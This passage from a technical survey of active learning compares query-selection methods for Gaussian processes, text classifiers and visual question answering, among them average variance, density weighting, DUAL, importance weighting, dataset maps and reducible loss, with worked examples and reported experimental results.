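A related remedy uses prediction error instead of entropy. In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) sample reference points from a reference distribution, which describes the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. For each candidate query, they calculate the expected variance at every reference point after the query is answered, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

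In a Gaussian process, a reading at $x$ reduces the variance at a reference point $u$ by

$$\frac{c(x,u)^2}{s^2(x)+\sigma^2},$$

where $c(x,u)$ is the current covariance between the two. A candidate therefore gets credit only for its connection with the places that matter, and its own uncertainty appears in the denominator. In the row of three, a first sensor in the middle leaves an average variance of 0.50, against 0.56 for one at an end. In the row of five, the best pair is again the second and fourth sites.

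Cohn and colleagues tested the method with two other kinds of model on a simulated two-joint robot arm. The learner had to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. At each step it compared 64 random candidates using 64 reference points. With one of the models, a mixture of 60 bell curves, its error was consistently about a third of the error from random queries. They compared the method only with random queries, so the results don't show how much the averaging improves on querying the most uncertain point.

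Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not account for bias, the part of the error that comes from a model of the wrong shape. If a straight line is fitted to curved data, for example, averaging the variance would not reveal the curve.

Engineers have since combined this criterion with Gaussian processes. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes using it to choose control inputs when fitting models of building energy systems, because picking the point of highest variance ignores the effect on predictions elsewhere. The criterion takes more computing time, since the learner must calculate the change in variance across the whole region for every candidate.

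The average-variance criterion moves queries inward, but the region's geometry still affects where they fall. Bånkestad and colleagues found that the queries concentrate in a frame just inside the border. They also tried to correct the variance itself with a kernel that adds mirror images of the data beyond the edge. This removed only 7% of the excess border queries in two dimensions and 28% in six, because reflected data contain no new information.

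Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, correct the score instead. They calculate the variance each location would typically have if the measurements were evenly spread. Where this exceeds the centre's typical variance, they reduce the score in proportion, so a corner with twice the centre's typical variance has its score halved. The correction consistently improved the reconstruction of the unknown function across 16 synthetic and two real test problems. Without it, choosing the location with the highest variance at each step could do worse than a design fixed in advance when there were few measurements.

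### When the readings should change the plan

Entropy, mutual information and average variance depend only on covariances. Jarl and colleagues worked on the surface of a sphere, which has no border. Highest-variance and averaged criteria both behaved much like a rule that always measures at the point farthest from all earlier ones. Refitting the kernel to the readings after each step changed little.

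Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, argues that this wastes measurements. If the noise variance is known, a learner that minimises average variance will keep sampling an input that has no effect on the output, so long as that input varies a lot. In one test problem, the output is $y = 0.01x_1 + 2x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ has variance 2 and $x_2$ has variance 0.2. Apart from the noise, $x_2$ accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the output. The average-variance criterion still concentrated its queries along $x_1$ and did no better than random sampling. A mutual information criterion also did no better than random sampling, though Sapsis's version concerns the link between input and output and is not the one Krause and colleagues use.

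Sapsis's alternative keeps the average but changes the weights. The learner chooses the query $h$ that minimises

$$Q(h) = \int \frac{p(x)}{p_{\hat y}(\hat y(x))}\, v(x;h)\,dx.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the input, $\hat y(x)$ is the current prediction, $p_{\hat y}$ is the estimated density of predicted outputs, and $v(x;h)$ is the variance of the prediction at $x$ after a query at $h$. The criterion differs from Cohn's only in the denominator, which gives uncertainty more weight where the predicted output is unusual. If two inputs are equally common but one has a predicted output that is ten times rarer, the variance at that input gets ten times the weight.

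Earlier readings now affect the next query because they determine $\hat y$. An input with no apparent effect on the output never leads to an unusual prediction, so the learner spends less effort on it. In 400 runs of the test problem, the new criterion gave more accurate estimates of the output's variance than the alternatives. On a 20-input problem with very noisy readings, its error was about a tenth of the others' from the first few queries. On a non-linear problem where both inputs mattered and varied by similar amounts, it did about as well as the average-variance criterion.

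The weights suit Sapsis's aim of estimating the whole distribution of outputs, including rare and extreme ones such as giant waves. Someone who mainly needs good predictions for ordinary cases may not want them. The weights also depend on the current estimate, so if the first few readings make an important input look irrelevant, the learner may be slow to correct the mistake.

Jarl and colleagues instead use the readings to estimate where the function is steep, and they measure more densely there. They derive that the density of measurements should be proportional to the steepness raised to the power $2D/(D+2)$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. With two inputs the power is 1, so an area that is twice as steep is measured twice as densely. The estimate may be flat because the function is flat or because the learner has taken few measurements there, so they keep a minimum density everywhere.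 This method brought gains beyond those from the border correction. The tests scored each design by predicting every point from its nearest measurement, and the formula aims to minimise the error of that same kind of prediction, so the gains might be smaller with a different way of predicting.

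## Ambiguous but untypical texts, and weighting by density

A learner that always queries the text it is least certain about can waste labels on texts that have little in common with any others, even though a collection of texts has no physical edges to attract queries. The usual remedy is to favour texts that are similar to many others, much as mutual information favours central sites for sensors. This helps most when there are few labels, but it can make the learner less likely to query texts from a rare class.

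### Rare subjects in the news

Uncertainty sampling for text began as a way to find rare examples. Lewis and Gale (1994) used it in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* to build classifiers that recognise news stories on a given subject. If one story in 1,000 is on the subject, 500 random stories will usually include none.

The experiment used 371,454 Associated Press headlines, with 51,991 of them set aside for testing. The ten subjects, which included Ireland, Burma and bonds, each accounted for between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three headlines on the subject. In each of 249 rounds, the classifier estimated the probability that each remaining headline was on the subject, and the learner got labels for four of those closest to 50%, two above and two below. Each run ended with 999 labelled headlines.

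They measured success by F1, which combines the share of relevant headlines that the classifier finds with the share of the headlines it selects that are relevant. In most cases random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000, and the largest reduction in labels was 500-fold. Uncertainty sampling also beat labelling the most probable matches on all ten subjects.

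For six subjects, 999 headlines chosen by uncertainty sampling gave a better classifier than all 319,463 training headlines (for Burma, an F1 of 0.65 compared with 0.46). More data should not make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their word-selection method kept too many words when the training set was large. The comparison with the full set therefore makes uncertainty sampling look somewhat better than it is.

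### Two ways to reach 50%

Lewis and Gale's classifier adds up the evidence from individual words, a method called naive Bayes, and then adjusts the total. Suppose a simpler version has to sort messages into baseball and hockey. For a message with words $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ it computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{baseball}\,|\,\text{message})}{P(\text{hockey}\,|\,\text{message})} = \log\frac{P(\text{baseball})}{P(\text{hockey})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i\,|\,\text{baseball})}{P(w_i\,|\,\text{hockey})}.$$

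If the two sports are equally common, the first term on the right is zero. A word that is equally frequent in both also contributes zero. So does a word that is absent from the training data, provided that data contains equal amounts of text about each sport. A message can therefore get a prediction of 50% because its words for one sport cancel out its words for the other, or because none of its words appeared in training.

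A message in Hungarian would fall into the second group. Its predictive entropy would be 1 bit, the maximum, so uncertainty sampling would choose it. But its label would give the classifier evidence only about Hungarian words, which no other message contains. A message about ticket prices might have an entropy of 0.8 bits and be far more useful to label, because hundreds of other messages share its vocabulary.

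The Hungarian message corresponds to the isolated point on the decision boundary in Settles's drawing. It is less clear how often such texts seriously harm learning. Roy and McCallum's *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001) states that uncertainty sampling "often fails" by selecting outliers, while Settles writes only that others have suggested this. In Settles's test on 2,000 real baseball and hockey messages, uncertainty sampling reached 81% accuracy after 30 queries, compared with 73% for random sampling, and stayed ahead for all 100 queries.

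### Disagreement weighted by density

Query by committee, a relative of BALD, trains several models on the same labels and queries the text on which their predictions differ most. Like BALD, it tends to favour unfamiliar inputs.

McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, therefore weighted the disagreement by the density of texts around the candidate. Their improved method needed fewer than two-thirds as many labels as earlier committee methods. They then combined it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled texts and trains on those too. The combination needed slightly more than half as many labels as either technique alone.

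The second result suggests that the pool is useful for more than choosing queries. The unlabelled texts show which words occur together, so a label on one typical message can indirectly help the classifier label many others.

### Estimating the error that a label would remove

Roy and McCallum called density a "rough heuristic", because it doesn't measure how a label would affect other predictions. They proposed to estimate that effect directly, in five steps:

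1. Take a candidate text $x$ and one of its possible labels $y$.
2. Add the pair to the training set and retrain the classifier.
3. Compute the average predictive entropy over the other unlabelled texts.
4. Repeat for the other labels, and average the results using the current probabilities $P(y|x)$.
5. Do this for every candidate, and query the one with the lowest average.

This applies the idea behind Cohn and colleagues' averaged variance to classification. The learner no longer queries the Hungarian message, even without a density term, because the predictions for the other messages stay the same whichever label it gets, so the average entropy doesn't fall.

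With two classes and 1,000 unlabelled texts, the procedure takes 2,000 retrainings and about two million predictions to choose one query. Roy and McCallum reduced the computation by updating only the word counts that a new text changes, and by considering a random 250 candidates at each step. Choosing a query then typically took less than a second, while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document. Fewer shortcuts are available for other models. Settles notes that the computation grows sharply for models that label every word in a sentence, and that most applications have been simple two-class problems.

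Roy and McCallum compared their method with density-weighted committees, which McCallum had also helped develop. In the first test, the classifier started from six labels and had to separate messages about computer graphics from messages about a windowing system. The new method took 16 queries to reach 77% accuracy, and the committees took 68. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the figures were 42 and 70 queries. On job advertisements, the new method took 5 labels to reach 82%, while the committees and random sampling each took 36.

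In the graphics test, an average of 9.8 of its first ten queries were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, compared with 5.8 for the committees. Such documents contain much of a newsgroup's vocabulary, so one label affects many predictions.

The main weakness is in step 3, which uses the classifier's own entropy to estimate its error. A label that makes the classifier more confident looks like an improvement even if the new predictions are wrong. Roy and McCallum defend this by arguing that the most useful labels usually agree with what the classifier already predicts for most texts. They also tried estimating the error from the probability of the top label instead of entropy, but this did no better than random sampling, and they had no explanation.

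### Information density

Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, went back to density and put it in a general form. Their information density score is

$$\mathrm{ID}(x) = \phi(x)\left(\frac1U\sum_{u=1}^{U}\mathrm{sim}(x,x_u)\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is any base score, such as entropy or committee disagreement. The bracketed term is the average similarity between $x$ and the $U$ texts in the pool, and $\beta$ sets how much that average counts. With $\beta=0$ the formula reduces to the base score.

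Suppose text A has an entropy of 1.0 and a mean similarity of 0.05, like the Hungarian message, and text B has an entropy of 0.8 and a mean similarity of 0.4. With $\beta=1$, B scores 0.32 and A scores 0.05. The scores are equal when $0.8\times0.4^\beta = 0.05^\beta$, which gives $\beta = \ln 0.8/\ln 0.125 \approx 0.11$. A scores higher only when $\beta$ is below that value, so even a mild density weighting is enough to reject an outlier this isolated.

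The weighting can also be too strong. Text C in the table is very typical, with a mean similarity of 0.7, but the classifier is already 89% sure of its label, so its entropy is only 0.5.

| $\beta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.48 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.42 | B |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | C |

At $\beta=1$ the learner queries a text whose label it can nearly predict. The formula doesn't determine the right $\beta$, and the best value may change as labels accumulate.

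The similarities don't depend on the labels, so a program can compute them once and store them. Each query then takes about as long as in plain uncertainty sampling. Settles and Craven tested information density, along with many other methods, on several collections in which the task was to label the parts of a text, such as the names in a sentence. It did well on most of them, though no method was best on all of them.

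### When density weighting stops helping

A year earlier, Donmez, Carbonell and Bennett (2007), in *Dual Strategy Active Learning*, had followed density weighting over a longer run of queries. The version they studied multiplies a point's expected error by the density of the data around it. On diabetes data and in telling the letter O from D, its error fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Plain uncertainty sampling started more slowly but kept improving and overtook it. They saw the same pattern in another group's earlier work on text.

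In their explanation, the classifier is at first uncertain about many points, including plenty in dense regions, so the points with the highest product are both uncertain and typical. Once the learner has labels for enough of these, the remaining uncertain points are mostly in sparse regions. Points like text C then have the highest product, but their labels have little effect on the error.

Their own method, DUAL, begins with density weighting and tracks the estimated error on the unlabelled data. When that estimate almost stops falling, DUAL switches to a weighted sum,

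$$(1-\hat\varepsilon)\times\text{uncertainty} + \hat\varepsilon\times\text{density},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is an estimate of the error that uncertainty sampling would leave. In a sum, low density can no longer cancel high uncertainty. With the entropies and similarities above and $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$, text A scores 0.905, B 0.76 and C 0.52. A beats B whenever $\hat\varepsilon$ is below about 0.36. Late in training, then, DUAL deliberately goes back to isolated points, at the risk of querying some that are useless.

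They tested DUAL on six two-class problems with 100 queries each. DUAL switched after about 40 queries on average. Well after the switch, its error was lower than that of continued density weighting by 50% for the letters M and N, 40% for O and D, 30% for image segments, 27% for V and Y, 10% for the DNA problem splice, and 6% for diabetes. DUAL also beat plain uncertainty sampling on five of the six problems.

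For V and Y, DUAL switched too late, and moving the switch to the true crossing point made it the best method. On splice, sampling by density alone was the worst method for about 40 queries and then the best, the reverse of the usual order. None of the six data sets is text, and each result averages only four runs, so there is little reason to expect the same crossing point on other problems. The early advantage of density is better supported, since it also appeared in the earlier text experiments.

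### What counts as similar

A density score depends on how the program represents a text. If it compares word counts, "striker misses penalty" and "forward fails from the spot" have a similarity of zero. With a neural network that places texts with related meanings close together, their similarity would be high. If switching to such a network raised text A's mean similarity from 0.05 to 0.35, A would score higher than B even with $\beta=1$.

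In a neural network the representation also changes during training, so the same text can be isolated in one round and typical in another. Alqithami (2026) points out in *CÆNL* that a different training objective can alter later queries even when the acquisition function stays the same. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Alqithami kept using entropy to choose images and added a penalty that draws images of the same class together in the network's representation. With 60% of the images labelled, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points. The gain comes from both better training and different queries, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

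A more serious problem is that a text can look untypical because it belongs to a rare class. Suppose 1% of texts are in the rare class, and that similarity averages 0.5 between texts of the same class and 0.05 between texts of different classes. A rare text then has a mean similarity of $0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.05\approx0.055$, and a common one has about 0.50. With $\beta=1$, a rare text with the maximum entropy of 1 bit scores lower than a common text whose label the classifier predicts with 98.5% confidence. On Lewis and Gale's headlines, a weighting this strong could steer the learner away from the stories it was meant to find.

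Density is no protection against useless inputs that come in large groups, either, because they are one another's neighbours.

### A boundary that settles in the wrong place

Avoiding outliers does not ensure that boundary queries will find the best classifier. Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, give an example in which the inputs lie on a line in four groups, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. A learner that always queries the point closest to its boundary ends up with 5% error, however many labels it gets, although a boundary with 2.5% error exists.

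One arrangement of labels that produces these figures is as follows:

| Group | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | positive |
| 2 | 5% | negative |
| 3 | 5% | left half positive, right half negative |
| 4 | 45% | negative |

The classifier must make a single cut and label everything to the left of it positive. The best cut is between groups 1 and 2, because it misclassifies only the left half of group 3.

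The learner starts with a few random labels, most of which come from the two large groups, so its first cut falls somewhere between them. If the cut lands in group 3, nearby queries return positive labels on the left and negative ones on the right. The queries move toward the middle of the group, and each answer seems to confirm the cut. The learner never queries group 2 and misclassifies all of it.

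Density weighting wouldn't help, because it multiplies an uncertainty score that is close to zero for group 2. Expected error reduction may also fail, because the classifier estimates its own error and would count its confident mistakes on group 2 as correct.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, corrects the bias by making the queries partly random. Each input has some probability $p$ of getting a label, and a labelled input then counts $1/p$ times in training. If the learner queries points in group 2 with a probability of 0.1, each queried point counts ten times, so on average the group keeps its proper weight. According to Langford's slides, the learner eventually finds the best available classifier under any rule that never sets $p$ to zero. Very small probabilities produce very large weights, which make the results erratic, so the method also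 has to control their variance.

In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu instead use clusters in the data. In the example on the line, a few labels from each cluster would expose the mistake in group 2.

### Parts of a rare class that the first examples leave out

Lewis and Gale had a mild form of this problem. When their three starting headlines were unrepresentative of the subject, the learner took a long time to find more. But they measured success on each subject as a whole, so we can't tell from their scores whether the classifier had missed part of it.

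Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured this directly in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, with DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the classifier. In practice, people find the first examples of a rare class by searching for keywords, which can skew the sample. For instance, searching for "birth control" turns up news coverage that leans heavily towards Catholic views of contraception.

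One of their tasks was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set had 100 comments, half of them hate speech, all of it against Muslims. The learner then chose 1,000 more over ten rounds. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Method | Share found of hate speech against other religious groups | F1 for the whole class |
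|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 2% | 0.06 |
| BALD | 9% | 0.10 |
| Random | 17% | 0.13 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 0.16 |

Least-confidence sampling failed in the same way as the learner on the line. The classifier placed hate speech against other groups outside the target class with high confidence, so the learner rarely queried it.

Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, and queries the texts it most confidently classifies as unlabelled. This selects texts unlike those already labelled, without using the main classifier's predictions. Of the 101 hateful comments the method found, 94 were aimed at groups missing from the starting set.

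Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the success. The Core-Set method also queries texts far from the labelled ones, but it recovered only 16% of the missing groups' hate speech, for reasons Silcock and Löwe could not identify. Precision was below 20% for every method, so most of the comments the classifiers flagged were not in the target class.

The ranking was quite different on a second task, where the target class was world and sports news, cut down to 1% of the articles. The starting set included only world news. Least confidence recovered 90% of the sports articles and had the highest F1, 0.73, against 0.63 for discriminative active learning and 0.41 for random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that sports articles are easy to recognise once the learner has labelled a few. So uncertainty sampling still works well on a rare class if the classifier can separate that class from the rest,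 but it can do worse than random sampling on a vaguer class.

### Combining uncertainty with coverage

Many recent methods try to cover the pool as well as query uncertain texts. BADGE represents each text by how its label would change the last layer of the neural network, and picks a varied batch of texts with large changes. Uncertainty Herding, which Alqithami uses as a comparison, balances a text's uncertainty against how well the chosen set covers the pool. These methods reduce repetition within a batch, but their uncertainty scores still come from the current classifier. In the hate speech test, BADGE found only 10% of the comments against missing groups.

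Other methods rely on the arrangement of the data and ignore the classifier's confidence. *k-Volume* (Tron, Celisse and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual density weighting. For each unlabelled point, the method finds the smallest ball around it that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k=4$ in the experiments. It then samples queries with probability proportional to the ball's volume. Points in sparse regions have larger balls, so the method favours them by design.

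Suppose two regions of equal size contain 900 and 100 points. Random sampling would choose from the first nine times as often. The ball around each point in the second region is about nine times as large, so k-Volume chooses from both regions about equally. Tron and colleagues prove that, as the pool grows and $k$ grows with it at a suitable rate, the method approaches uniform sampling over the whole region the data occupy.

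This helps with rare classes, but it also brings back the danger of querying outliers, especially when the inputs have many dimensions. In two dimensions, doubling the distance to a point's neighbours multiplies its chance of selection by 4. In 20 dimensions, it multiplies that chance by about a million, so most of the queries could go to a few isolated points. This may be why the method did poorly in a simulated 20-dimensional problem with one dominant class. Tron and colleagues attribute that result to the number of dimensions.

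A second version avoids the difficulty by measuring distances between the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of between the inputs. It was consistently among the best methods in their tests on tables of data and on images. But it treats the Hungarian message the same as any other message with a 50/50 prediction, and they did not test it on text.

In their tests, TypiClust, which queries typical points from different clusters, was the best method on a simulated problem with five equally common classes and the worst when one class dominated. On images of handwritten digits, it led only between about 60 and 110 labels, after which the second version of k-Volume overtook it. Donmez and colleagues had found much the same limit to density weighting, the older remedy, 19 years earlier.

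## Visual questions that no model could learn

Density weighting can't screen out large groups of useless inputs, and such groups occur in practice. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found them in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The models of the time couldn't learn to answer a quarter or more of the questions, and active learning methods tended to query those. The result is more than five years old, and newer models could answer some of the questions that the older ones couldn't learn.

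### Seven methods against random choice

The study compared random choice with seven other ways of choosing questions. Three used the predicted probabilities: least confidence, entropy, and entropy averaged over several slightly different versions of the network. Another was BALD. The remaining three were forms of Core-Set that measured an input's distance from the labelled ones by its picture, its question, or the two combined.

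Karamcheti and colleagues used four datasets. VQA-2 had a pool of 400,000 human-written questions with 3,130 possible answers, and GQA had 900,000 computer-generated questions with 1,842. VQA-Sports and VQA-Food were subsets of VQA-2 with about 5,000 and 4,000 questions and only 20 possible answers each. The researchers built these subsets to check whether the large number of answers was the problem. The five models ranged from two versions of logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on pictures paired with text. Each run started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool, and the learner added another 10% in every round.

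No method consistently beat random choice. On VQA-Sports, the active methods matched random choice with one of the stronger models and did worse with LXMERT. Least confidence came out slightly ahead on the two small datasets with an older network, the LSTM-CNN, but that network's results also varied the most between runs. The evidence for Core-Set is thinner. An exact run on VQA-2 would have taken up to nine days, so the team used a faster approximation there and left out LXMERT.

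One result suggested that the data was at fault. When a model already had labels for half of VQA-2, adding the other 200,000 labels raised its accuracy by only 2%.

### Mapping what a model learns

To look for the cause, the team used Dataset Maps, a tool that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, had introduced a year earlier. One trains a model on a fully labelled dataset for $E$ epochs, or passes through the data, and records the probability $p_e(y^*|x)$ that it gives to the correct label $y^*$ after each epoch. The mean is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

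$$\mu = \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y^*|x), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y^*|x)-\mu\big)^2}.$$

Three invented examples show the main regions of the map:

| Region | Probability of the correct answer after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Hard to learn | 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

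In the text datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, most examples were easy to learn, and the hard ones were often mislabelled. On the map of VQA-2, 25–30% of the questions fell in the hard-to-learn corner. Karamcheti and colleagues thought labelling errors were too rare to explain so many.

In a random sample of 100 hard-to-learn questions from VQA-2 and GQA, every question belonged to a recognisable group. The VQA-2 questions required either reading text in the picture, as in "What is the first word on the black car?", or outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. The GQA questions were either underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things, or needed several steps of reasoning, such as finding a box, then the road beside it, then the vehicle on that road.

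Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers, which differ from the rest of the data but cluster together. Suppose a pool consists of ten equal groups, three of them unlearnable, and similarity averages 0.5 within a group and 0.05 between groups. Every question then has a mean similarity of 0.095, so density weighting leaves the ranking unchanged. *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes grouping images into clusters and relying on the ordinary members of each cluster to outweigh its outliers, which also can't work if the whole cluster is unlearnable.

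These groups also don't fit neatly into either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. A person can read the word on the car, so the answer isn't noise. But more labels of the same kind didn't enable these models to read, so the uncertainty remained. The shelf question is closer to real noise, because even a perfect model would have to guess which object the questioner meant.

### Why the methods chose them

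Random sampling picked hard and easy questions in proportion to their numbers. In early rounds, the active methods picked many of the hardest questions, those with a mean confidence below 0.25, and turned to easier ones only as the hardest ran out.

Least confidence selected these questions because it scores each question as one minus the probability of the model's best guess. A model that can't read might give its best guess at a word on a sign a probability of 5%, which produces a score of 0.95. A question it has partly learned to answer, with a best guess at 60%, scores only 0.40. Labeling the first question gives the model one word on one sign and doesn't improve its guess about the next sign.

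Core-Set ignores the model's confidence and selects examples that differ from the labelled ones, so it also chose these questions. The model failed to learn a useful representation of them, so labelling some did not make the others look less different, and Core-Set kept choosing more.

BALD's selection of these questions is more surprising, since the formula is meant to subtract uncertainty that no label can remove. The way Karamcheti and colleagues approximated it probably contributed. They used dropout, running each question through the network ten times with a different random part switched off each time, and treated the resulting versions as plausible parameter settings. If half of the versions give 90% to "stop" as the word on a sign and the other half give 90% to "taxi", BALD is high, at 0.53 bits, because the versions disagree confidently, as if a label could establish which were right.

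With enough labelled signs, an exact Bayesian learner would correct this. Settings that confidently guess words would keep failing, settings that predict 50/50 would fit the data better, and the BALD score would fall towards zero. Dropout doesn't guarantee this correction. It switches off the same share of the network however many labels there are, so the resulting versions of the network can keep making different predictions for every new sign. BALD then counts the model's inability to read as uncertainty that more labels could remove.

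The order of the queries may have made matters worse. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a language model failed to train on small sets of the most ambiguous examples, and that replacing some of them with easy ones fixed this. A learner that postpones the easy questions risks the same failure.

### Removing the hard questions

To test their explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues ranked the questions in the pool by confidence multiplied by variability, removed the lowest-ranked ones and reran the experiments. With half of the pool removed, the active methods at best needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% of the pool gave a smaller gain, and removing 10% gave the smallest.

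If 25–30% of the pool was hard to learn, hard questions made up at most 60% of the half that the team removed. The ranking also catches easy questions, because their variability is so low (the three examples in the table have products of about 0.03, 0.15 and 0.0003). But the easy questions are unlikely to explain the gain. An uncertainty method would mostly have skipped them anyway, so removing them should help random selection more than it helps the uncertainty method.

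VQA-Sports and VQA-Food had fewer hard-to-learn questions, yet active learning did little better on them, which is harder to explain. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that the methods still sought out the harder questions that remained. That fits their account, but it also suggests that the size of the unlearnable groups isn't the only factor.

*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (Snijders, Kiela and Margatina, 2023) offers modest support from a different task. The researchers trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their pool combined 20,000 sentence pairs from each of three datasets, and each run ended with 4,000 labels. Neither entropy nor BALD consistently beat random choice. When the researchers removed hard-to-learn pairs, accuracy on a separate dataset rose from 75.6% to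 77.8% for entropy and from 74.3% to 75.8% for BALD, while random choice stayed at about 74%. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs.

The two studies differ on when uncertainty methods start to favor hard examples. In the language task, the methods chose mostly easy pairs at first and hard ones later. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model with few labels has unreliable confidence and can find the difficult examples only after it has learned something. They started with 500 labels, while the smallest starting set for VQA-2 was about 20,000.

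### A map that needs every answer

The experiments are good evidence that unlearnable questions caused the failure, but they don't provide a way to avoid it, because both coordinates of the map depend on the correct answer. The team had to train on labels for all 400,000 questions to find the half of VQA-2 worth labelling. Karamcheti and colleagues acknowledge this and call the removal only an analytical tool.

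Drawing the map on data outside the training set doesn't solve this. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) shows how to do so by recording a model's predictions on the held-out examples after each epoch, but the calculation still uses the probability of the true class. An active learner has only the probability of the answer it ranks highest, which is low both for unlearnable questions and for useful ones that the model hasn't learned yet.

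A usable filter would have to predict learnability from the question and picture alone. Karamcheti and colleagues propose redrawing the map after each round from the labels collected so far, and training a second classifier to recognise unlearnable questions. This would waste some labels in every group, and they did not test it.

Such a filter could also remove too much. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. It reached 77.9% accuracy, versus 73.3% for a model trained on a random third, and did better on a separate test. WinoGrande has carefully checked labels and few examples in the hard-to-learn corner, so its hardest third probably includes many puzzles that the model could learn. So a low position on the map doesn't by itself show that an example is useless.

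### Reducible loss

Another way to tell the two kinds of hard example apart is to ask whether a model can predict the answer after training on other data. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, set aside a holdout set $D_{\text{ho}}$ and looked for the training example $(x,y)$ that would most improve predictions on it. Measuring this directly would require a training run for every candidate. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut, much as it did for BALD:

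$$\log p(D_{\text{ho}}|D,x,y) = \log p(D_{\text{ho}}|D) + \log p(y|x,D,D_{\text{ho}}) - \log p(y|x,D).$$

Here $p(D_{\text{ho}}|\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the holdout labels. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so only the other two matter. Writing the loss $L$ for minus the log of the probability given to the correct label, and replacing the model trained on both datasets with one trained on the holdout set alone, they arrive at the reducible holdout loss:

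$$L[y|x;D] - L[y|x;D_{\text{ho}}].$$

The second term estimates the loss that would remain without training on the example. A few invented probabilities show the effect:

| Example | Current model's probability for the correct label | Holdout model's probability | Current loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Learnable, not yet learnt | 20% | 80% | 1.61 | 1.39 |
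| Unlearnable | 5% | 6% | 3.00 | 0.18 |

A rule that picks the highest current loss would choose the unlearnable example, while a rule based on reducible loss favours the learnable one. The reducible-loss rule also tends to skip isolated examples, because the holdout set contains few similar ones, so the model trained on that set has a high loss on them too.

The method worked well on noisy data. Clothing-1M contains over a million pictures from the web, many with wrong labels. Averaged over several networks, selecting by reducible loss needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order to reach the same accuracy, and final accuracy was 2% higher. The holdout model could be small and inaccurate; its accuracy in this test was only 62%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers gave 10% of the images random labels. Final accuracy was then 28% when selecting by highest loss,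 85% with random order and 91% with reducible loss.

Mindermann and colleagues, however, were choosing which labelled examples to train on, not which unlabelled ones to send to a person. Their formula contains the label $y$, so it doesn't save any labels in visual question answering. It suits web data, where labels come with the data and computing time is scarce, and *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) extends it to another setting in which the data already exist. Mindermann and colleagues also warn that it may neglect minority groups, since rare examples affect the holdout loss less.

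### When untypical queries help

Learners need some atypical examples. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training pictures show a land bird against land or a water bird against water. A model can score well on these pictures by using only the background, but it will then fail on a duck in a forest. The rare mismatched pictures show that the label depends on the bird rather than the background.

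Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that least-confidence sampling picked out these pictures without any instruction about backgrounds. On test data where half of the backgrounds were mismatched, it beat random choice by 11 percentage points, and it matched random choice's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. On other datasets, the gains were 9 points for wildlife photographs, 2 for spotting people in scenes and 1 for product reviews.

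Without pretraining, the same networks gained nothing from active learning or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining separates features such as bird type and background more cleanly. Their measurements support this only weakly. A simple classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% without, where guessing would give 25%. Even with pretraining, active learning didn't beat random choice on tumour tissue or satellite images, which are unlike the photographs used in pretraining.

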